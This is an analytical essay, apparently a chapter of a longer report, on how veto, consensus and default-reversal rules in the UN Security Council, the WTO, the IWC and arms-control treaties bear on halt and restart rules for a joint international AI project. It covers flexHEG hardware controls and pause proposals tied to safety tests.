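Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, any non-procedural decision needs nine yes votes out of fifteen and the agreement of the permanent members. By long practice, a permanent member that abstains counts as agreeing, so only a vote against is a veto.

The article also requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, though not when it votes on coercive measures such as sanctions. Members mostly ignore this duty. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960 compliance has been extremely rare. Members disagree about what makes a state a party to a dispute, and no one has settled the question. When Russia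 vetoed a draft resolution on Crimea in 2014, the other permanent members did not raise the duty, perhaps because others might later have raised it against them.

SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives the count up to 7 April 2026:

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Of these, since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
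| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 320 | 88 |

Those 320 vetoes blocked only 265 proposals because members sometimes veto together. Vetoes blocked two more proposals, in September and October 2026, bringing the totals to at least 323 vetoes and 267 proposals.

The frequency of vetoes has varied a great deal, although the veto rule has not changed. Before 1990, members cast about five vetoes a year, many of them Soviet vetoes of applications for UN membership. In the 1990s they blocked only ten drafts, the fewest of any decade. Security Council Report counts 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the next ten, more than three times the annual rate. The seven drafts blocked in 2024 were the most since 1986. How much a veto rule obstructs an institution therefore depends heavily on how well its members get on. Founders of a joint project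 would probably negotiate its rules while relations were good, and those rules might still apply after relations worsened.

Members also use the veto differently, which the totals don't show. France and the United Kingdom last used it in December 1989. All fifteen vetoes that China cast between 2007 and 2025 accompanied Russian ones, so the drafts would have failed even without China's. The United States often votes alone. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists two American vetoes in 2025, both on the Middle East, and the other fourteen members voted yes both times.

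### Drafts that never reach a vote

Veto counts omit drafts that sponsors weakened or never put to a vote because a permanent member had threatened to block them. Diplomats call this the pocket veto or hidden veto. According to Global Policy Forum, an organisation that monitors the UN, permanent members give private warnings before a vote, which lets them change other members' positions without damaging their own public reputation. It says these warnings nearly always set one permanent member against the rest of the Council.

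Nobody knows how common this is. A written record exists only if somebody circulates a draft as a Council document, which sponsors seldom do unless they expect it to pass. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where an open or implied threat prevented meaningful action. It proposes that a think tank or university record threats systematically by asking Council members which state made each threat, in what setting, and what the draft would have contained. Even then, sources might disagree about whether a conversation had amounted to a threat. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal, which is enough to show that the practice exists but not to measure its effect.

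A joint project would have the same problem. If its staff know that one government will refuse any larger run, they will stop proposing larger runs, and the minutes will show few refusals. That may do no harm, but it is more serious if staff stop proposing a stricter security standard because one member would find it expensive. Drafters could require the technical staff to publish their recommendations to all members before consulting any government privately, so that each proposal is on record even if nobody votes on it.

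### When deadlock ends something

Many of the Security Council's operations run on mandates that expire, so blocking a renewal ends the operation. The phrase "veto paralysis" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that a blocked Council leaves things as they are.

In October 2026 this left the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, there since 1991, with a mandate due to expire at the end of the month, although no draft had proposed ending it then. The United States proposed ending the mission on 30 April 2027, replacing it with a political one and endorsing autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Eleven members voted for this, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11* (2026), but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a simple one-year extension. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that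 three members voted for the extension, one voted against and eleven abstained, so it failed without a veto. The mandate was therefore due to expire the next day. A week later the mission's future was still unsettled, according to Global Arab Network's *Moroccan Sahara Dispute Stalls Following UN Security Council Session* (2026).

Other permanent members have deliberately used renewals this way. *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) reports that China vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Macedonia in February 1999. China argued that the mission had done its job, but Macedonia had also recognised Taiwan. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the expert panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea, TRT World reported.

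An expiry date can also force a compromise. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a renewal of the UN's system for sending aid across the border into Syria, and the Council then agreed to reauthorise it. Denmark credited the agreement to pressure from the ten elected members. Russia defends the veto in general as a right that makes Council members look for compromises, and the Syrian case gives that argument some support. However, Russia vetoed another draft on the same aid system a year later.

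Permissions that expire would give the members of a joint project the same power over its work. Drafters who do not want that need to say what happens when members agree that work should continue but disagree about the terms.

### How far the charge of paralysis carries over

The comparison with the Security Council is misleading about the effects of deadlock. The Council responds to wars it did not start, so when a permanent member vetoes a ceasefire resolution, the war continues. A joint AI project would itself build the model it is meant to control. A member that refuses a larger training run stops the project from building a more capable model, and this prevents harm if the main danger is the model itself.

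The comparison with the Security Council holds better when the danger comes from outside the project. If a rival company or state is training a comparable model, blocking the project's expansion does not stop the rival, and the members are in much the same position as a Council deadlocked over a war. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the project has a monopoly or a lead, as does the case for easy halts.

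A veto can also block protective decisions inside the project. Suppose the members have already released a model, and researchers find that it helps users write dangerous malicious software. Withdrawing the model, restricting access to it or paying for better defences all require action. If that action needs unanimous agreement, one member can leave the public exposed by blocking it, just as one permanent member can block a ceasefire resolution. Similarly, if halting a run needs several votes, the run continues until enough members agree to stop it.

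For each kind of decision, a drafter should therefore ask what continues if the vote fails and who bears the consequences, rather than whether vetoes cause paralysis in general. By that test, a veto over withdrawing a dangerous model is much harder to defend than a veto over expansion, which is often tolerable.

### Attempts to get round the veto

UN members have tried for decades to reduce the damage from Security Council deadlock without amending the Charter, because an amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members. The most ambitious attempt was the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 3 November 1950 during the deadlock over the Korean War. Every UN member has one vote in the Assembly, and none has a veto. Under the resolution, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter and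 recommend collective measures, including armed force. Nine Council members can refer a matter to an emergency session of the Assembly, which can meet within 24 hours, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it is procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. Recommendations there need a two-thirds vote.

The Council has made eight such referrals. The most recent, over Ukraine in February 2022, was the first since 1982. The Assembly has started the procedure itself five times. It has recommended the use of force only once, in Korea in 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that recommendation did more than endorse what the Council had already decided.

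The procedure has had some practical results. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Council of Europe created one six months later. But the Assembly can only recommend action and lacks the Security Council's power to bind states. Moving a dispute to another forum helps to record evidence, coordinate willing states and show how isolated a government is. It could not compel a member of a joint project to stop a training run on its own territory.

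A more modest reform followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted a Liechtenstein-led proposal to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless an emergency session is already considering the matter. The vetoing state gets an early place on the list of speakers. It does not have to explain its veto, but by March 2026 every permanent member that had cast a veto had chosen to speak at these meetings.

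Security Council Report concludes that the debates have improved transparency but have not curtailed the use of the veto. The rise in 2024 fits that conclusion but does not prove that the debates had no effect, since relations among the permanent members were also getting worse, and nobody can observe the vetoes that members decided not to cast. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly's president said at a debate on 1 October 2026 that the procedure is no substitute for effective action by the Council.

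The permanent members that still use the veto have not joined voluntary pledges to limit it. By March 2026, 130 UN members had signed a code of conduct promising not to vote against credible drafts meant to prevent or end mass atrocities. France and the United Kingdom were the only permanent members to sign, and neither had cast a veto for more than thirty years. A similar declaration by France and Mexico had 107 supporters, but no permanent member other than France supported it.

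A duty to explain a veto may be more useful in an AI project than at the UN, where governments already know roughly why Russia or the United States votes as it does. A government that refuses a larger run because of a test result has information the others need. Drafters could require a written reason within a few days, with a confidential version for technical staff if the reason involves secrets. The veto would still stand, but members would learn whether to change the safety plan, repeat the test or offer the objector something else.

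### Why the powerful demanded a veto

Defenders of the veto usually argue that the United Nations would not have existed without it. The League of Nations, its predecessor, let any member of its council block action, and it operated without the United States. At San Francisco in 1945, the major powers proposed limiting the veto to the permanent members, which they considered an improvement. Smaller states objected that this violated the equality of sovereign states and would freeze the power relations of 1945. Security Council Report recounts that an American delegate, Senator Tom Connally, told them they could defeat the veto but would tear up the Charter if they did, and then tore up a copy of the draft.

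The great powers also defended the veto on principle. Enforcing the Council's decisions could require their armies, and they said they should not have to accept such obligations through decisions they had not agreed to. The veto also lets them stop one another from using the institution in a way that might lead to war between them.

Research on other international organisations makes the defence plausible. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that security organisations and smaller organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity, and that unanimity makes states more willing to join and to comply with what they have agreed. However, people surveyed who work at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. The review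 also gives an example of a powerful state staying out when it disliked the voting rule. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, did not adopt the weighted voting that the United States wanted, and the United States did not join.

None of this shows that states need a veto over everything. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a US plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. States that broke the rules would face swift penalties, which no state could veto. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the commission. The plan did not change the veto in other matters.

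The Soviet Union refused. It proposed to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and insisted on keeping the Council's veto intact. From its point of view, a majority of states friendly to Washington could have voted to punish it, while the United States kept its bombs until the control system was in place. On 30 December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

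Historians cannot isolate the effect of the veto clause, because the order of disarmament and the intrusive inspections were also serious obstacles. Dean Acheson, who led the committee behind the report Baruch adapted, thought the clause added little and would make Soviet acceptance very unlikely. Punishing a great power by force would have meant war under any voting rule.

Baruch's distinction is still useful. A state that vetoes an expansion refuses a new risk, while a state that vetoes a finding against itself escapes an obligation it has already accepted. A joint project could let every member veto expansions but not findings against itself. In 1946, however, the state that most feared an unfair majority would not join on those terms, and a state with a large share of the world's AI chips might react the same way.

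### The Iran snapback: a veto turned round

In 2015 negotiators found a way to reverse the Council's default without abolishing anyone's veto. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto any resolution to restore them.

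Security Council resolution 2231 kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions on Iran by requiring a vote to continue sanctions relief. Any state participating in the nuclear deal could notify the Council that another participant was failing significantly to keep its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the Council adopted none by the deadline, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions came back automatically.

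Russia and China could no longer veto the sanctions, because restoring them did not require a vote. The United States, Britain or France could veto the continuation of relief. A participant that was also a permanent member could therefore restore sanctions alone, by sending the notification and then vetoing the resolution to continue relief. Germany could start the process but could not guarantee the result alone. In the terms used for AI projects, this is close to *s* = 1. The power was temporary, since the resolution that created it was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

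The first attempt to restore UN sanctions on Iran under resolution 2231 failed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020, after the Council had refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran, the United States notified the Council of Iranian non-compliance. It argued that it could do so because resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, saying that a state that had left the deal could not use a right that belonged to its participants. The Council's president said that the lack of consensus prevented further action, and nobody put a resolution to the vote. In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government acted as if they were not in force. A new American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

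The default was supposed to be automatic, but it depended on whether others accepted that whoever had started the clock was entitled to do so. The resolution did not say who would settle that question. A joint AI project would face a similar dispute if a member tried to order a halt after it had stopped paying its share or announced that it was leaving. The treaty should say when a member loses the right to order a halt, who decides in a doubtful case, and whether work stops during the argument.

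The second attempt worked, at least formally. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, when Iran had already enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution that South Korea, as president, had submitted to continue the sanctions relief. SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025) records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian draft to postpone the deadline failed by the same margin. Nobody needed a veto, because the supporters of relief were far short of the nine votes required. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

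Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European states' notification was invalid because those states had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. Russia and China, both permanent members, therefore did not recognize the sanctions, which most Western governments treated as binding.

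A year later, the dispute spread to enforcement of the sanctions. A panel of experts to monitor them required an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026, with eleven members in favour, two against and two abstaining (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Global Issues reports that in the Assembly debate that followed, China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal, the subsequent pressure campaign and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations.

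The snapback changed the legal default, but it could not make Russia and China cooperate, and it did not cover the later decisions needed to make sanctions work. A rule that lets one member stop a training run has the same weakness if all the members must appoint the inspectors who confirm the stop.

### Trade disputes: automatic rulings and missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed a default on a larger scale. Under the earlier trade system, a dispute panel's ruling took effect only if no member objected, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so adoption is practically automatic. Lawyers call the old rule positive consensus and the new one negative consensus, or reverse consensus.

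The members kept positive consensus for appointing the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals against those rulings. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers and began to block appointments. Each appeal needed three judges, so when fewer than three remained in December 2019, the body could no longer hear new cases.

This also damaged the automatic part of the system. A ruling cannot take effect until any appeal is over, so a losing state could block it indefinitely by appealing to a body without enough judges to hear the case. Losing states thus regained much of the blocking power that the 1995 reform had taken away. Some members set up a substitute appeal system, but it binds only those that join.

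Whether or not the American complaint was justified, one state could disable an automatic rule by refusing a routine decision that the rule depended on. Anyone drafting a reversed default for a joint project should list the routine decisions it depends on: appointing evaluators, approving their budget, giving them access to the model and renewing their contracts. Any of these that requires consensus needs its own fallback. For example, incumbents might stay in office until the members agree on successors, or last year's budget might continue.

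### Whose caution governs

Whether a consensus rule favors caution depends on the change being proposed. If every member must agree to scale up, the most cautious member decides how far the project goes, but if every member must agree to tighten a safety rule, the most risk-tolerant member decides how strict it becomes.

Suppose nine members prefer different limits on the computing power of a training run, at 30, 40, 50 and so on up to 110 units. The current limit is 80, and changing it takes all nine votes, so it stays at 80. Then a worrying test result makes every member lower its preferred limit by 20, to between 10 and 90. Seven members now want a limit below 80, but the member that prefers 90 refuses, so the limit stays at 80 even though every member has become more cautious.

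Now let fewer votes be enough to lower the limit, while raising it still takes all nine. If members always vote for a change towards their preferred limit and do not bargain, the results are:

| Votes needed to lower the limit | Where the limit settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 |
| 7 | 70 |
| 9 | 80 (no change) |

In general, if *k* votes can lower the limit, it falls to the *k*th-lowest of the members' preferred limits, if that is below the current one. It then stays there, because the most cautious member will not agree to raise it unless its own preference is higher. A limit that is easy to lower and hard to raise protects against sudden danger, but it also makes an overreaction hard to correct.

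Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found the same problem in a technical proposal. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In their basic design, a few major states or blocs, the "approvers", must all sign any update to the rules. They point out that the most risk-tolerant approver then dominates, and that adding approvers will generally make the system more risk-tolerant, since a new approver may tolerate more risk than any existing one.

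They nevertheless see good reasons for consensus. A majority that could tighten the rules alone might write one that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, or threaten to do so until that rival shared its technology. Major states would foresee this and demand a veto. The example with nine preferences leaves out this risk of easy tightening because every member in it wants a stricter limit only for safety.

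Under their solution, each update would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock by default. If the approvers could not all agree on new rules, some fraction of them, perhaps a majority, could extend the current ones. If all must sign an extension, any approver can shut down every chip, and a state that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could use this to disable everybody else's. If one signature is enough, the most permissive approver can keep the old rules in force, and might secretly go on using them after agreeing to stricter ones. Requiring a majority avoids both extremes, although with only three approvers, two could extort concessions from the third.

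Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the single veto as a merit, since AI development would then continue only while all the major stakeholders consented. They think this would be more feasible if it covered only chips used for research and development. Chips that run existing models, especially in critical systems, would fall back on basic rules that allowed ordinary use but not the development of new models. A deadlock would then stop development without switching off services that people rely on. They warn that such a fallback would be technically very hard to build into early versions.

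### Tightening and inspection in the MIRI draft

In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto a higher limit on training, which fits the draft's aim of preventing superintelligence, but each can also veto a lower one. As chips and methods improve, a limit that was safe when the parties signed may become dangerous, and either country could then keep it in place by vetoing a reduction.

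The technical body can change limits for thirty days in urgent cases, but a longer change needs the Executive Council's approval. A stricter limit set this way therefore lapses after thirty days unless both powers want to keep it. This is the reverse of the Iran snapback, in which the stricter regime returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it.

The draft would serve its purpose better if it had different defaults for looser and stricter limits. A looser limit could still lapse after thirty days without the council's approval, while a stricter one could stay in force as long as at least one council member supported it. This would let the more cautious of the two powers decide. However, either power could then use a strict limit to hold back the other's companies, and a power that feared this might refuse to join. Since the limits apply to both, each would at least have to accept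 the same restriction on its own companies.

Inspections raise Baruch's problem. Under Article X, any party may ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it suspects of breaking the rules. But the inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and the article does not exclude an accused council member from the decision. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection, and China could likewise block one that the United States requested. Parties outside the council have no such vote, but in every case the inspected party and the party making the request must both approve the inspectors.

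The accuser could still gather evidence after a refusal. The draft lets the United States and China run their own verification, including through satellites and other intelligence, and requires the technical body to give both of them everything it learns. It also protects whistleblowers. A refusal might itself look suspicious. But the next steps are much more dangerous than an inspection. Article XI lets the council respond to a violation, but the council must first find that one occurred, and the accused could probably block that decision too. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence to take "protective actions" on its own, including sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort. The council reviews these for compliance. A veto over inspections could therefore push a dispute towards force by removing a peaceful way to settle the facts.

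The simplest fix is to deny the accused a vote. Security Council members have neglected their duty to abstain, which suggests that the text should define who counts as accused, for instance the state where the site is located, to avoid arguments during a crisis. In a council of two, excluding the accused would leave the decision to the accuser alone, and the main protection against harassment would be the draft's existing limit of twenty challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory. Another fix is to reverse the default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

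## How a halt ends

The restart threshold, *r*, determines how long a halt can last, so it matters as much as the halt threshold. If any one of nine members can halt a training run and all nine must agree to resume it, the member that ordered the halt can keep the run stopped for as long as it likes, or end it permanently, by voting against a restart.

If restarting work takes *r* votes out of *n*, a lasting halt needs *n* − *r* + 1 supporters. In a project of nine, that is one member if *r* = 9, three if *r* = 7 and five if *r* = 5. By setting *r* below *n*, drafters can therefore let one member start a halt without letting it prolong the halt alone. If *r* is low, though, the halt may end within hours. With *r* = 5, five members that disagree with the objector could vote to restart before anyone has repeated the test that caused the alarm. A project with a low *r* therefore needs a minimum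 period during which no vote can end the halt.

Honest mistakes rarely cause an indefinite halt, because members can vote again. If each of the nine members approves a safe restart 95% of the time and judges the matter afresh each month, the run has a 95% chance of resuming within three votes. A halt can last indefinitely if one member never changes its mind, perhaps because its interests differ from the others' or because it would be embarrassed to admit a mistake. More votes do not help then, so the rule has to provide another way to end the halt.

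### The same disagreement under different rules

Suppose one member halts a run on day 0, two others support the halt, six want to resume, and nobody changes sides. The run resumes at very different times depending on the rule for ending a halt.

| Rule for ending the halt | What happens | When the run resumes |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must vote to resume | Three refuse at every vote | Never |
| Seven must vote to resume | Only six ever do | Never |
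| Work resumes on day 30 unless five vote to stay stopped | Only three do | Day 30 |
| The halt expires on day 60 and nobody can renew it | Members wait | Day 60 |
| Two members must renew on day 30, three on day 60, five on day 90 | Three members renew twice, then fall short | Day 90 |
| Work resumes once the model passes a stated test, which takes three weeks | The evaluators run the test | Day 21 if it passes, otherwise whenever it does |
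| An expert panel decides by day 45 and reviews any refusal every 90 days | The panel reports | Day 45 if it approves, otherwise day 135 at the earliest |

The second and third rules differ mainly in which side must gather the votes. Three members can keep the project halted if resuming takes seven votes, but not if extending the halt takes five. The Iran snapback worked by shifting the burden of finding votes from one side to the other. The choice of rule makes no difference when members largely agree, but it decides the outcome when neither side can reach its threshold.

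Everyone can plan around a fixed expiry date. But members that want to resume can just wait for it, so they have little reason to help the objector investigate. They may also use the time to prepare more data and hardware, so that the run restarts faster or larger than before.

Requiring a rising number of members to renew a halt gives a lone objector time to persuade others and ends the halt if the objector fails. This is roughly the reverse of Intelsat's rule, under which some decisions needed fewer votes after sixty days. In the earlier example of nine members judging independently, requiring two or three votes for a halt instead of one prevented more than 90% of false halts and missed few additional dangers, while requiring five missed more than a quarter of dangers. Raising the requirement to two or three therefore adds little risk, but raising it to five adds much more unless members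 have learned something in the meantime.

### The whaling moratorium

The ban on commercial whaling is the main example of a temporary stop that lasted. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) decides most matters by simple majority, but its founding convention (reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946) requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change the binding rules on catches. Lifting a ban therefore takes the same majority as imposing one.

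In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure received one more vote than it needed. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all and lacked the data to set safe limits. So some governments voted for a pause until the science improved, while others opposed whaling for reasons that no scientific result would change.

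The new rule required the commission to keep the zero limits under review, to assess their effects by 1990 at the latest, and to "consider modification". *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita 2013) collects statements by governments that presented the rule as temporary. Spain's delegate called it "just a temporary interruption", and a year earlier the British had told the commission that they did not have a permanent ban in mind. Morishita, a Japanese official who later chaired the commission, concludes that anti-whaling campaigners misrepresent the rule. Even on that reading, the commission only had to consider a change. The rule set a deadline for the review but no expiry date, so the limits stayed at zero if members could not agree to change them.

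The commission's Scientific Committee did complete the scientific work, spending more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits. According to one committee member whom Morishita cites, the method was so cautious that applying it worldwide would close almost all fisheries. The committee recommended it unanimously, but the commission did not adopt the finished version at its 1993 meeting. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking what the point of a scientific committee was if the commission treated its unanimous recommendations "with such contempt".

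IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the commission accepted the method but required further steps before anyone could use it. The main step was to set up a system of inspectors and observers to enforce the limits. Negotiators spent the next decade on observers, DNA registers of whale meat and the division of costs. In 2004 the chair proposed a package that would have ended the ban on a fixed date and confined commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years. Some governments objected to any link between completing the inspection system and lifting the ban. Japan's proposal to lift the ban failed in 2005 by 23 votes to 29, and the working group reported an impasse a year later.

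Morishita says that opponents added a new condition whenever the whaling countries accepted one. This is one side's account, and he concedes that an inspection system was a logical requirement. But the IWC's history confirms that members were still arguing about what the conditions were long after the committee had finished its work.

In 2010 the commission's chair and vice-chair proposed a ten-year compromise that would have kept the moratorium in the rules. The whaling countries would have caught far fewer whales, and the commission would have accepted the remaining catch. The plan failed, and Morishita blames campaigners and media that presented it as the end of the moratorium. If he is right, the moratorium had become a symbol that governments could not be seen to weaken, even to reduce the number of whales killed.

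Japan made its last attempt in September 2018, with a proposal that would also have let a simple majority change the catch rules. IISD's *Highlights and images for 14 September 2018* (2018) reports that it lost by 27 votes to 41. IISD also reports that members had voted 40 to 27 the day before to adopt a declaration in favour of keeping the moratorium. Japan's notice of withdrawal, described in the campaign group EIA's *Japan’s decision to quit the International Whaling Commission is officially confirmed* (2019), took effect on 30 June 2019. According to Scroll.in, Japan's government said that differing positions on whales evidently could not coexist in the commission. VnExpress' *Japan to withdraw from International Whaling Commission* reports that Japan then planned to resume commercial whaling in its own waters and stop hunting in the Antarctic.

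The three-quarters rule only partly explains this history. A simple-majority rule would not have lifted the ban in 2005 or 2018, because most voting members wanted to keep it. In 2006, however, a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. A simple-majority rule might have ended the ban then, although governments may vote more freely when the result is not binding.

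The default outcome mattered more. In 2018 only 60% of those voting supported the declaration for the moratorium, which would not have saved a ban that expired periodically and needed three-quarters of the votes for renewal. The same threshold blocks new protection. In Lima, a proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 74% of the vote, 40 to 14, according to World Animal News' *Denied Protection Again*. The moratorium has lasted forty years. When the latest meeting closed in Hobart in October 2026, supporters of "sustainable use" withdrew a resolution that would have opened a path back to whaling, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

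The case shows that governments can agree to a pause while disagreeing about whether it should ever end, and that they will then fight over the conditions for ending it. It does not show that temporary stops outlast their usefulness, since many members regard the outcome as a success. A joint AI project could face the same dispute if some members wanted time to make a model safe and others hoped nobody would ever build it. Before the first halt, the founders would do better to settle whether halts are meant to end. They should also make clear whether a date in the text is a deadline for discussion or the day work resumes.

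### Conditions for lifting a limit

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when states should relax a shared limit on the computing power used for training. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed the agreement and that they cannot physically stop one another's development. A halt inside a joint project is a smaller matter, but the project's members also have to decide what would make it safe to resume.

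Finke surveys earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them defines the conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and ends, so they offer little precedent for a halt that ends when the danger has passed. Some use dates instead. The START treaty on nuclear arms was to last fifteen years, and its successor, New START, was to last ten, with one possible extension of up to five. The parties agreed on that extension shortly before the treaty would have expired. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any one party could end the treaty for everyone after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. Other treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, have no end date.

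He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met when the risk has really fallen and not before. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if states keep a plausible way out when their own assessment changes, without which they are more likely to break the agreement. It has precedent if earlier treaties used something similar successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. His grades are:

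| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
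| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. "Preparedness", which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only one that scores high on accuracy, but Finke calls measuring it an open problem. He gives an absence of incidents medium accuracy, which seems too high for a halt. A model that nobody is training or using causes few incidents, so their absence is weak evidence of what would happen after a restart. Finke gives a similar warning about relaxing limits.

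He also points out that parties may manipulate a condition for relaxing a limit. Companies that profit from frontier AI will try to satisfy the letter of the condition whether or not the risk has fallen. Others may try to keep the limit in place after development has become safe. If relaxation depends on a period without incidents, someone who opposes it can cause one. If it depends on a particular state joining a global project, that state can keep the limit in force by staying out. In a joint project, the member whose companies would gain most from the model has a motive to make the release test easy. A member that is behind, or that has a rival project at home, has a motive to make the test impossible to pass, so neither should write it once a halt has begun.

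An expert panel avoids some of this, because it can notice when someone has met a condition only on paper. But members must decide what to ask it. If they ask whether unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe, the panel must weigh unemployment against rogue AI and choose how much risk is acceptable, and governments may not want to hand over those judgments. Finke proposes asking instead whether researchers have solved particular problems that members agreed on beforehand, much as mathematicians judge solutions to a list of prize problems. This is easier for governments to accept, but useful only if the list contains the right problems. The whaling commission's scientists had a narrow question and answered it unanimously, but they could only advise. If a panel is meant to end halts, its decisions need to take effect unless members vote to overturn them.

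Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding restrictions two years later. For AI, he would instead set restrictions from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

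The weakness of this plan is that the limit apparently lapses by default if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension. A state that wants to build larger models therefore need only reject every proposal for five years. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity seemed unlikely. That would reduce the danger, but the plan would still need a rule for when the subset cannot agree either.

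Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default. Their agreement has no end date, and changing it takes consensus on the Executive Council, which holds a review conference every three years. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after AI safety researchers have had years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and after other safeguards are in place. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might be too short and that leaders can always end a long halt early. The whaling record gives reason to doubt that leaders can, since ending a halt early requires the agreement of members that may prefer it to continue. The two plans differ mainly over whether it is worse for a limit to lapse while the danger remains or to outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues choose their default for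 a ban on superintelligence because they think the harm would be irreversible, but members of a project that exists to build frontier models would be unlikely to accept a halt with no end date for a single run.

### Tests as a condition for restarting

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early proposal to tie restarts to safety tests, and Lawfare calls it the most developed proposal for a pause. The scheme is for companies. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons, its developer stops training and releasing it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The first developer then isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes once the models reach a safety threshold.

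Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be higher than the one that triggered the pause. A model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Otherwise a developer could make a small change that brought the model just under the original threshold, and a slightly different test might trigger another pause a week later. They leave both thresholds undefined and expect that whoever applies them will need discretion.

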